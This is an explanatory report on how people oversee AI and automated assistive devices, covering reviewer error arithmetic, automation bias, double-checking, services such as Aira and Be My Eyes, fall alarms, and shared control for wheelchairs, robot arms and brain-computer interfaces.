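*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI, combining results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people.

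A short calculation suggests why. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

$$e \times c > (1-e) \times h.$$

If an app is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer corrects 80% of its errors, the reviewer fixes 24 of every 1,000 answers. But if they also change more than about 2.5% of the right answers to wrong ones, they add more errors than they fix. If the app's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to about 0.8%. So as the app improves, a reviewer of the same quality can go from reducing errors to increasing them. Letting an unsure reviewer ask for a new photograph is safer than letting them replace the answer, because a delay does less harm than a wrong correction.

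The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and today's models outperform people on many more tasks. Assistive technology also calls for a slightly different comparison, because a blind person deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know if the app and the reviewer together do better than the app alone. A sighted assistant who can see the bottle clearly should easily improve on the app's results, but one who has only the blurred photograph that caused the app's error may not.

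More recent work has tested whether people who know about AI are better at resisting its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw correct recommendations, even though all the doctors could consult other sources and knew they did not have to follow the model. A good device would make far fewer errors than this, so a real reviewer would have even less reason to be suspicious. However, the doctors in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* did not change any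 of the system's correct answers to wrong ones, so human feedback on AI is not always harmful.

People may also lose the skills they need to check AI's work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

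*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* generalizes such findings, arguing that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. According to the paper, AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

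The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers use people's responses to train later models, so a careless approval could count as evidence that the output was good. It proposes three remedies: deliberate pauses that make people think, rotation of reviewers, and practice doing the task without AI.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from people who write software. Its case is strongest for devices that act on the user's behalf, such as an agent that fills in forms for a blind person and asks for approval at every page. Deskilling applies less neatly, because using an app to read labels doesn't make anyone less able to see them. But a blind person who relies on the app may stop marking bottles with rubber bands or raised stickers, and would need those marks if it failed. The proposed pauses would slow some users far more than others. An extra confirmation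 takes most people a second, but someone who selects letters with an eye tracker already works slowly, and may learn to confirm everything without checking.

### What makes a second review worth having

The procedure has to ensure that the reviewer's reading is independent, because good intentions are not enough. In Ana's case, the assistant read the label before hearing what the app had said. A service can enforce this order by hiding the app's answer until the reviewer has typed in a reading, then having software compare the two. NRC guidance on SPAR-H, a simplified method that borrows from THERP, supports asking for a written answer. It treats a second checker as likely to repeat the first person's mistake if the two know and trust each other and there is no form to fill in, as when a husband glances at his wife's screen and says it looks right.

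Entering a reading takes longer than agreeing with one, so an independent check needs time and an available person. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten the check. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based tracking improved adherence in some studies, though the evidence was limited and inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk cases and giving staff the time to do them. These checks are even harder to arrange in a home than on a ward, because a carer may be the only other person there.

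People's performance also typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, according to the SPAR-H guidance. No family can watch a device in half-hour turns all night, so it is better to leave continuous watching to software and have people respond to specific events. Time per case matters too. In the grading workshops of Faas and colleagues, hurried experts had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

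Two independent readings of the same bad photograph can still agree on the wrong number. The SPAR-H guidance attributes dependence between errors to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one step to the next, and says that new information from any source can break that dependence. For a medicine, this information could be a second photograph, the pharmacy's record, or the user's memory of what the doctor said. In the 14 studies that Eze and colleagues could combine, the most effective measures against medication errors were technologies built into the work, such as dose calculators and connected infusion pumps. The studies differed greatly, and few tested a second person directly. Even so, checking against reliable data, where possible, may be a better use of money than adding a second reviewer.

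Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Screening programmes have interval cancers for this purpose, but a remote assistant who misreads a label will probably never hear about it. The maker of a device can have two people review the same sample and estimate how many errors both missed. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) analyses a trick for this that the mathematician George Pólya published in 1975. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same errors, the total number of errors is roughly

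$$\frac{ab}{c}.$$

Say a sample contains 100 wrong readings and each reviewer finds 80. If they work independently, both will find about 64 of the same errors, so together they find 96 and miss 4. The formula then gives the correct total of 100. Under THERP's high dependence, 72 of their finds would overlap, so together they would find 88 and miss 12. The formula would then give a total of 89, which implies only one missed error. The more the reviewers share blind spots, the fewer missed errors the formula estimates, even though they miss more. To guard against this, the maker can plant some labels with known errors in the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

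Reviewers also need to know which of them should act. Koyama and colleagues list two social reasons why double-checks fail: each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. Both can happen with an assistive device. If a fall detector alerts two sisters at once, each may assume the other is on her way. The detector could instead alert one sister first, then the other if the first hasn't replied within a few minutes.

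Deference is harder to fix with a rule. The user often has less training than the pharmacist or can't see what a sighted helper sees, and may drop a well-founded doubt as soon as the other person sounds sure. An assistant can read the label aloud and then ask whether it matches what the user expected, so that a clue like the dose Ana remembered isn't lost.

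## How do existing services put people behind the AI?

Ana's assistant knew nothing about her tablets until she called him. Aira, a Californian company that connects blind people with trained visual interpreters by phone video call, has instead tried involving a human from the start. In a pilot with Google DeepMind that began in May 2025, an interpreter silently followed every conversation between a blind user and an AI.

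Most services for blind people use human time more sparingly. Some let the user ask a person to check the AI's answer, and others don't offer this. With fall alarms, a sensor starts the process instead of the user, and the service treats the user's silence as a reason to send help.

### The silent interpreter

Aira's name stands for "artificial intelligence remote assistance," but its early attempts to build its own AI fell far short. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, explained the history in the National Federation of the Blind's *Google and Aira announce an AI visual interpretation pilot*. Aira had promised users not to share their call data, so it could not give its existing data to a partner. Instead, it offered users free minutes for opting in to a new programme, Build AI. Google DeepMind used the Build AI sessions to train a version of Project Astra, its research prototype of an assistant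 that talks about live video.

A tester started a session with a separate button in the Aira app. The AI greeted the tester, watched the video from the phone and answered questions aloud. It could also watch for an item, such as bananas at a market, and tell the tester when it came into view. Meanwhile, one interpreter watched and listened. Otillio gave the interpreter two jobs: noting the AI's weaknesses so the developers could fix them, and taking over when necessary. An interpreter might step in if the AI made something up and this looked like a problem, or if the tester was getting frustrated. The tester could also ask for a human at any time. According to Aira, a takeover ended the AI session, so the tester had to start a new one to use the AI again.

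The interpreter was on the loop by Baum and Laux's criterion, because the AI's answers reached the tester without anyone approving them. The interpreter could correct a mistake only after the tester had heard it. That is soon enough when the AI misreads a thermostat, but may be too late when the tester is at a kerb. Aira and Google asked testers not to use the AI for outdoor navigation, and the AI could not operate a computer remotely.

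Mosen objected that such limits could be patronising, since blind people are responsible for their own safety and have their hearing and their canes. He pointed out that a tester could not use the AI at an outdoor farmers' market but could if rain moved the market indoors. Otillio largely agreed. He said the main worry was crossing streets, and that with an interpreter on every call, the pilot could probably support cases like the market. Human backup can therefore give users more freedom by reducing the need for blanket bans.

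The interpreter had the advantage of seeing the same live video as the AI, and could ask for a better view after taking over. But they heard the AI's answer while they looked, so their check was primed, like most of the nurses' checks. They also spent much of the session just watching, which is when factory inspectors did badly. Having to note the AI's weaknesses may have kept them alert, but it could also have tempted them to let a session continue when the AI was struggling, to see what it did next.

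Testers mainly gave up privacy to take part. Danielsen (2025) reports in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* that they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and agree to share session data with both companies. They had 72 hours to withhold a session from AI training, but leaving the programme did not remove data they had already shared.

Aira says it does not share calls that contain sensitive information, such as bank statements or prescription details. Its *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* also tell testers not to use the AI for sensitive matters, such as financial information, and warn that Aira may remove people who do. So testers were not allowed to use the most closely supervised AI for some of the documents that most need a second check. Ana could not be sure whether her bottle was allowed, because Aira lists labels among the suitable tasks and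 prescription details among the sensitive ones.

### What the pilot has not shown

Neither Aira nor Google appears to have published how often the AI was wrong in these sessions, how often interpreters took over or how many errors they missed. When the pilot began, Otillio told the National Federation of the Blind that it was too early to give a hallucination rate, but that he expected it to start "high". He also mentioned a white paper in which Aira had professionals check AI sessions, and said the rate varied with the image. That work used fixed questions about fixed images, which he considered simpler than live video. The non-disclosure agreement kept testers from sharing their own accounts.

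A takeover rate alone would be hard to interpret because it would combine takeovers caused by AI errors with those caused by user frustration, unsupported tasks or a preference for a human. A falling rate could mean that the AI had improved or that the interpreters had stopped paying attention. Aira could tell these explanations apart by having a second interpreter review a sample of recordings without knowing what the first one did. The two would also have to agree on what counts as an error. In Otillio's example, an AI that calls a black power bank blue has made a mistake, but the mistake hardly matters to someone who wants to know how much charge is left.

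It is also unclear whether an interpreter still watches every session. In 2025, Aira's *Project Astra* stated that a trained interpreter monitored every AI call. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* still offered testers "live, professional, human oversight" in April 2026, and Android was still recruiting testers in July. But a copy of an Aira sign-up page, dated February 2026 and hosted on an unofficial site, offers "human verification, when you want it" and does not mention monitoring every call. This is weak evidence that Aira was moving from constant monitoring to help on request, because the copy may be inaccurate and the newer wording does not rule out monitoring.

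Aira would also find it hard to save money with one interpreter watching each AI session. In Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), Aira said that it had no plans to cut its few hundred human agents, because some tasks are still too hard for AI, such as telling how many stairs are left in a staircase. It also planned to lower its prices, since AI is cheaper than people. But an interpreter who silently watches a ten-minute AI session spends as long on it as one who does the interpreting, and Aira still has to pay for the computing. Aira also has trouble finding qualified interpreters, and its terms made testers' free minutes depend on staffing levels. To save money, it would have to let each interpreter watch several sessions or call one in only when needed, and either change would let more errors through.

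Everette Bacon of Aira told Semafor that interpreters can now quickly turn to AI themselves when they get an unfamiliar question. This probably makes them more useful on ordinary calls. But if a user calls to check an AI's answer and the interpreter asks a similar model, the interpreter may only repeat the original mistake.

### Asking a person to check an answer

Aira's lighter design, Access AI, works with photographs instead of live video. The user takes or uploads a picture, reads or listens to the AI's description, and can ask follow-up questions in text. The Aira Verify option sends the AI's response to a human interpreter, who confirms or corrects it. Zero Project's *On-demand, remote visual interpreting for the blind and low-vision community* (2024) gives the example of an employee who photographs a document before a meeting and has an interpreter check the AI's description.

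Access AI is free, according to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, and interpreters work around the clock. Live calls to them can cost money. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports that a professional service such as Aira costs about $65 a month. Users can also make one free five-minute call each day, and calls are free in places, such as shops, that pay for the service.

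Aira Verify uses human time well, because interpreters see only the answers that users want checked. But the interpreter receives the AI's answer along with the picture, so the design primes them towards that answer. The interpreter also has only a still photograph, and must contact the user again to see the other side of a bottle or get more light.

On Be My Eyes, only the user decides when to switch from the AI to a person. The AI describes photographs, and a separate button starts a video call with a sighted volunteer. The company's one firm rule, given in *Using Be My AI*, is that people should not use the AI for medicines, dosages or other safety issues. Volunteers do help with medicine labels, according to Be My Eyes. The rule works only if users know about it and follow it.

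Connecting to a volunteer takes 15 to 30 seconds, according to Be My Eyes' *Call a sighted volunteer*, and most calls last one to five minutes, although a volunteer may not always be available. A live call also makes it easy to check the AI's answer independently, because the user doesn't have to mention that answer and the volunteer can ask the user to turn a bottle, for example. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) found that Be My AI users turned to human helpers when the AI fell short.

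Volunteers, however, are untrained strangers. In comments on the *Aira Explorer* page of AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple devices, two people advised against showing bank statements to volunteers. One preferred an interpreter who had signed a confidentiality agreement. Users may therefore pay for a professional more to protect their privacy than to get a better reading.

Be My Eyes has published one figure on how often people ask for a human. In 2023, it reported that Be My AI resolved 90% of the problems that Microsoft customers brought to it, because only 10% went on to a human agent. Conversations with the AI took 4 minutes on average, and calls with an agent took 12. The 90% would include customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The agents may also have received the harder problems, which would explain some of the extra time.

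Mosen's experience shows how easily a user can miss a wrong answer. Before a trip, he pointed his phone at the screen of a portable charger, and an AI congratulated him on a 100% charge. A sighted person in the room told him it was 82%. He then tried the other AI services he had, and only one got the number right. He could have called an Aira interpreter, but without the person in the room he would have had little reason to, since 100% was the answer he hoped for.

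### Guided Vision in Gemini Live

On 1 October 2026, Google released Guided Vision, a feature for blind and low-vision people in its general assistant, Gemini Live. In *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, Keverenge (2026) describes how the user shares the phone's camera, hears what is in view and asks questions. If the AI needs a better picture, it tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back.

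Google developed the feature with Aira, including more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. But Keverenge's account of the launch mentions no interpreter who monitors the sessions and no way to pass a question to one. People seem to have been involved before the release, as testers and trainers of the system. This is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which can remove common faults for everyone but cannot stop a particular wrong answer during a session. A user who wants a person's help has to notice the problem, open another app and explain the question again.

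The camera instructions should prevent some mistakes, because many users struggle to get a whole label into the picture. They do little to help when the AI misreads a digit that is clearly visible. Google's warnings, as Keverenge reports them, concern movement more than reading. Google warns users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or detecting obstacles, or in place of a white cane, but reading tiny labels is among its suggested uses. Be My Eyes warns its users about medicines specifically, and Google could easily add a similar warning.

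### From a fall to an ambulance

A fall alarm cannot rely on the user to ask for a check, because the user may be unconscious. Telecare services, which support people at home through sensors and remote staff, therefore usually have the device trigger the check.

Suppose Tom, who is 84 and lives alone, trips on a rug late one evening. The detector on his wrist senses a sharp impact followed by stillness. It buzzes, sounds a warning and gives him 30 seconds to cancel. Tom is dazed and doesn't respond, so the detector connects him to a monitoring centre.

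An operator speaks to Tom through a loudspeaker and opens his record, which lists his health conditions, his contacts and how to get into the flat. Tom says he isn't hurt but can't get up. The operator calls his daughter, who doesn't answer, and then a neighbour who has a key. If Tom had hit his head, or hadn't answered at all, the operator would have called an ambulance. The operator keeps the case open until the neighbour confirms that Tom is up.

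Some smartwatches call a relative or the emergency number directly. This saves a step but leaves out the operator, who can often find out in a minute that nobody needs to come. In some areas, paid responders visit when no relative can.

If Tom says nothing, the service assumes he needs help, whereas Access AI assumes a blind user who says nothing has accepted the answer. Tom's service therefore protects people who cannot respond, but it also sends help to some who are fine. A deaf user may not hear the operator, and someone who cannot speak may be unable to reply, so the record has to include how to reach them.

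An example with invented numbers shows what each step contributes. Suppose a wearer falls twice a year, and the detector notices 90% of falls but raises three false alarms a month. That makes 1.8 real alarms and 36 false ones a year, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. If wearers cancel 90% of the false alarms, the centre receives 3.6 false alarms a year per wearer. If they also cancel 10% of the real ones, perhaps because they are embarrassed or expect to get up by themselves, it receives about 1.6 real alarms instead of 1.8.

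| Per wearer, per year | Real falls | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 2.0 | not applicable |
| Detector raises the alarm | 1.8 | 36 |
| Alarm reaches the centre | about 1.6 | 3.6 |

For a centre with 10,000 wearers, the 30-second pause cuts the load from 378,000 alarms a year to about 52,000, nearly a third of which are real falls. Without the pause, operators might well start to treat every alarm as false. But 19% of falls never reach the centre, roughly half because the detector missed them and half because the wearer cancelled the alarm. A service could catch some of the cancelled falls by having the device prompt the wearer again if it senses little movement over the next few minutes.

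If the detector misses a fall, the operator gets no alert from it. It may miss a slow slide from a chair, and it can't detect a fall while it is on its charger. A help button lets the person call for help themselves, if they are conscious and can reach it. By phoning every day, a service can find someone who couldn't press the button, though perhaps many hours after the fall.

The figures that matter most to Tom are how long people lie on the floor before help arrives and how many of them recover well. A quick answer from the operator does not guarantee either. If the centre answers in 20 seconds but the neighbour takes an hour to come, Tom still spends an hour on the floor.

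### Which errors get through

The designs differ most in who has to notice that something might be wrong.

| Design | Who starts the review | Delay | Cost | Who else sees or learns what | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aira AI, as in the 2025 pilot | The interpreter or the user | Seconds, but after the AI has spoken | Free to testers, with one interpreter per session | An interpreter follows the whole session, and Google may receive the recording | Errors the interpreter misses, or that the user acts on at once |
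| Access AI with Aira Verify | The user | The time an interpreter takes to reply | The AI is free | An interpreter sees the picture and the AI's answer | Errors the user does not suspect |
| Be My AI, then a volunteer | The user | 15 to 30 seconds to connect, then usually 1 to 5 minutes | Free | A stranger sees live video | Errors the user does not suspect |
| Guided Vision | The user, by opening another service | However long the other service takes | No human review included | Google's AI receives the video | Errors the user does not suspect |
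| Fall detector with a monitoring centre | The sensor, or the user with a button | The time to cancel, the call and the journey | Equipment and staff | Operators and contacts learn of the alarm | Falls the sensor misses or the wearer wrongly cancels |

A mediocre reviewer who sees every answer can catch more errors than an excellent one who checks only the answers users ask about. For example, if an app gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and its user doubts 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, she will ask for about 55 checks. If the reviewer corrects 95% of the errors she sends, about 6 of the 30 are corrected and 24 remain. An interpreter who silently monitors all 1,000 answers and catches only half of the errors would leave 15.

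However, that interpreter would have to follow all 1,000 answers, or about 67 for every error caught, while checks on request need fewer than 10 per error. A service with few interpreters can reasonably wait for requests when the questions are about everyday things like socks or soup, but 24 remaining errors would be hard to defend if the questions were about medicines.

One way to narrow the gap is to help users doubt wrong answers. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore an image in layers by touch instead of only reading a caption. Its participants became more sceptical of the AI's errors. If the user in the example doubted 60% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, without doubting more of the right ones, about 13 errors would remain, fewer than with the silent interpreter.

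Services for blind people could also use the same default as fall alarms. When an app recognises a medicine label, it could connect the user to a person unless she declines. If these calls took as long as Be My Eyes calls, someone who reads three labels a day would spend roughly 4 to 17 minutes a day on them, including the time to connect. She might accept a call for a new prescription but decline one for a bottle she opens every morning.

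## How is a device overseen when it must act within a second?

A user can wait for a second reading of a medicine label because the label will still be there a minute later. A powered wheelchair moving at 1 metre per second would travel 15 to 30 metres while its rider waited for a Be My Eyes volunteer to connect. Even someone already watching could not approve each command, because a controller that adjusts the motors 20 times a second issues 12,000 commands in a ten-minute trip.

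Robot arms pose the same problem, as do exoskeletons, powered frames that move the wearer's limbs, and brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a cursor or machine. People therefore have to do most of their checking before or after the movement. Beforehand, a therapist or the manufacturer can limit the device's speed, force and working area. During the movement, the user gives live commands and the software stops the device if it crosses a limit. Afterwards, someone can review the record and change the settings, much as clinicians do with insulin pumps.

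### Sharing the steering

In shared control, the software often blends the user's command with its own:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors, and *α* is the machine's share of control. At *α* = 0 the user has sole control, and at *α* = 1 the machine does. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for training robots through human corrections, uses this convention. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses *α* for the human's share instead, so a setting of 0.8 there would give the human most of the control. Anyone who reviews a device's settings has to know which convention its maker used.

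Suppose Rosa is driving her wheelchair towards a doorway. A tremor pushes her joystick 20° to the left, and any heading more than 10° to the left will hit the door frame. The software calculates that 5° to the left would take her through the middle. With *α* = 0.4, the chair heads 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14° to the left and hits the frame. With *α* = 0.8, it heads 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8° to the left and gets through.

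The next day, Rosa pushes the joystick 20° to the left on purpose, because she wants to reach a desk beside the door. The software again assumes that she wants the doorway. With *α* = 0.8, the chair heads 8° to the left and takes her out of the room. If the joystick's limit is 45°, the chair can head at most 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 5 = 13° to the left, so she cannot reach the desk even though her joystick works.

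No fixed setting solves both problems. The machine's share must be at least 0.67 to correct the tremor, but no more than about 0.63 for Rosa to be able to overrule it and reach the desk. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that calculating *α* is usually the hard part of blending, because it depends on the task, the user's skills, intentions and preferences, and the robot's own uncertainty.

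Better guesses about the user's goal would help. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) points out that many methods model the user's possible intentions as a bell curve centred on the current command. Such a curve can represent "somewhere around 20° to the left" but not "either the desk or the doorway".

Blending can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If a pillar is directly ahead, Rosa may steer 20° left while the machine steers 20° right. Either command would avoid the pillar, but with *α* = 0.5 the chair drives straight into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes this point about blending in general.

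Users often can't tell what the machine has inferred. In an example from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm has correctly inferred that its user wants a tissue and not the nearby cup, but the user doesn't know this and keeps working the joystick needlessly. The paper proposes that the arm make its goal obvious by how it moves, for instance by heading clearly towards the tissue. This would also help when the inference is wrong, because the user would see the arm set off for the cup and could correct it early.

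Another option is to let users choose how much help they get. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, asked 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to adjust how much a robot arm assisted them. All 17 settled on a level. Rosa could do the same, though she would still need a quick way to turn the help down when she heads for the desk.

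### Hard limits and whole subtasks

With a hard limit, the device follows the user's command unless it would cause a specific danger, such as a collision. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes a "minimal intervention" version, in which the robot changes the human's command only when a collision would otherwise be inevitable. Another option is traded control, in which the machine takes over a whole subtask. Rosa would select "go through the door", and the chair would do all the steering until it reached the other side.

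| Arrangement | Rosa's tremor at the doorway | Rosa's trip to the desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending with *α* = 0.8 | The chair gets through | The chair takes her through the door instead | A wrong guess affects every command |
| Hard limit | The chair stops before the frame, and she has to try again | The chair follows her command | The sensors may miss a step, or stop her when the way is clear |
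| Subtask | The chair drives her through once she selects the door | The chair drives her there once she selects the desk | She has little say in how it gets there |

A hard limit is the easiest of these to check in advance, because a tester can push the chair towards walls and steps and see whether it stops, without knowing where the rider wants to go. However, a limit only prevents harm, and someone with a severe tremor may need help to get through a door. A sensible design could combine modest blending, a subtask mode for difficult places and a hard limit that applies in both.

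A therapist or engineer can then use the chair's records to find where the blending goes wrong. If Rosa often steers against the machine near the desk, they can infer that it keeps predicting her goal incorrectly there.

### Less effort does not guarantee satisfaction

A robot can make a task easier without making its user happier. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries trained with a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They fetched six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Some controlled the gripper's position and angle themselves, while the others clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it automatically.

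The two groups took similar times overall, and the automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users were no more satisfied. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier conference paper on the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, reports average satisfaction scores of 2.00 for the automatic group and 2.19 for the manual group, on a scale from −3 to +3. With ten people, this difference is too small to show that users prefer manual control. In interviews, though, participants said they liked being in charge, but also saw benefits in the robot's autonomy.

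Needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (−0.9) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.3). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF's *Clinical Activities*, after practice the manual group was about as fast as the automatic group on the higher shelf but still slower on the lower one. A short trial could therefore make automation look more useful than it is for easy tasks.

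A study of robot-assisted feeding also found no clear preference for more automation. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, and eight others watched videos of the robot. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it presented the bite. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. Ratings of the four versions did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a real preference. People with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on questions about control and effort.

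Participants said they would accept failures in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. The researchers caused the errors deliberately, and the robot always recovered after one try, so users may be less patient with a robot that fails repeatedly with the same piece of food.

Full manual control is impractical for some people. One participant, who had access to a robot arm with no autonomous features, said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average. Even the "low-autonomy" robot planned and carried out the movements itself once the user had chosen between them.

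### Robots in the home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a test outside the laboratory with six people with motor impairments, each of whom used the robot to eat a meal in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. The robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts. For two of the six, it failed slightly more often than the 30% that Bhattacharjee's participants said they would accept. A typical bite took between 1 minute and almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

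Despite this, users generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Five of the six were confident they would remain safe. Users resolved 47 problems themselves through an app, 22 of them during one person's meal, when pop-ups kept interrupting the app. Researchers had to step in another 24 times, for example to move a plate or restart the software. They also made the robot 66% faster after the first participant's meal, a small example of how later review can improve the device for the next user.

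One of the six, a man with quadriplegia who is also a co-author of the paper, then used the robot at home for five days and ate all ten planned meals with it. In five of them, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites on its own. In the others, he sometimes had to take over. Poor lighting interfered with the software that located his face, and he didn't want the fork coming near his eyes. So he adjusted the arm's resting position so that one button press would rotate the fork straight to his mouth without using the software.

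This was possible because the robot offered several levels of control. He could pause it during any movement, choose from a list of next steps, or steer the arm directly. He called it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from depending on a caregiver at meals to needing one only on standby. He had hoped to eat while working, but could not because the robot needed too much of his attention. Researchers set up the robot and monitored its software, so the study does not show that he could use it safely with only a caregiver in the house.

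A user's commands can be unreliable too. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a 39-year-old man who used the electrical signals in his muscles to control a mobile robot at home for twelve days. The software was designed to recognise five gestures from each hand, but its precision was 76.6% for the right hand and 90.9% for the left. The researchers removed two of the right-hand gestures, which left him with fewer commands but made the robot less likely to act on one he hadn't given.

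These trials all used robot arms. Wheelchair riders may judge automation differently, because a wrong turn may take them off a kerb, while a robot arm that drops a piece of broccoli can try again.

### Copilots for brain-computer interfaces

Brain signals recorded through the scalp are weak and noisy, so a user may struggle to steer anything accurately with them. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) tested AI software that guesses the user's goal and helps them reach it. Three of the four participants had no disability. The fourth was paralysed from the waist down but could still use his hands, unlike many people who might need such a device.

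In one task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The copilot made the paralysed participant almost four times as good at this, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), reported a gain of 4.3 times for him and about 2.3 times for the others.

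Throughout each movement, the copilot estimated how likely the user was to want each target and pulled the cursor towards the more likely ones. Most of the benefit came at the end of the movement, where the copilot cut the median time needed to settle on a target from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. But the copilot had the targets' locations in advance. For a task without set targets, such as freehand drawing, Lee and colleagues say the system would work like an ordinary brain-computer interface.

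In another task, participants steered a robot arm to move a coloured block to a particular cross on a table. When the gripper came within 2.54 cm of a block or cross, the copilot took over and picked up or put down the block. Users still chose which block to move, but they could end up with the wrong one by passing too close to it.

| Participants | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
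|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Three participants without disabilities | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

The paralysed participant went from never succeeding to succeeding in almost a third of the trials. He did better in a longer task with four blocks, getting 93% of them to the right place in a median time of about six and a half minutes. One likely reason is that he could correct his mistakes in the longer task, whereas each trial of the shorter one ended as soon as he put a block down.

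The results probably overstate how well the system would work for other people. The researchers dropped two more people with paraplegia after one day because their brain signals were not clear enough for the chosen commands, though other commands might have worked. The paralysed participant could not complete a session one day because of strong phantom pain. Eduardo Fernández, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), notes that the tasks did not simulate daily life.

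A newer study, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, compares different amounts of assistance for several people coordinating several robots, from direct control to choosing only the goal. A 2026 editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, reports that more autonomy in this study significantly reduced the users' workload without making the robots less accurate or efficient. But the study cites earlier evidence that robotic assistance improves success while weakening the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions.

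More help can weaken a person's sense of agency, but *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites experiments in which people felt more in control when assistance helped them with an unpredictable system. When a machine helped at about the moment a person would normally react, people responded faster without a significant loss of agency. A prosthetic hand could wait that long before tightening its grip on a slipping cup. A wheelchair should not wait to brake, since at 1 metre per second a delay of 0.2 seconds would bring it 20 cm closer to a wall.

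Some brain-computer interfaces already work for long periods without supervision. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. The implant let him control a computer cursor and communicate through decoded speech. A cursor is much easier to leave unsupervised than a robot arm, because a user can undo many wrong clicks.

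### Taking over from a distance

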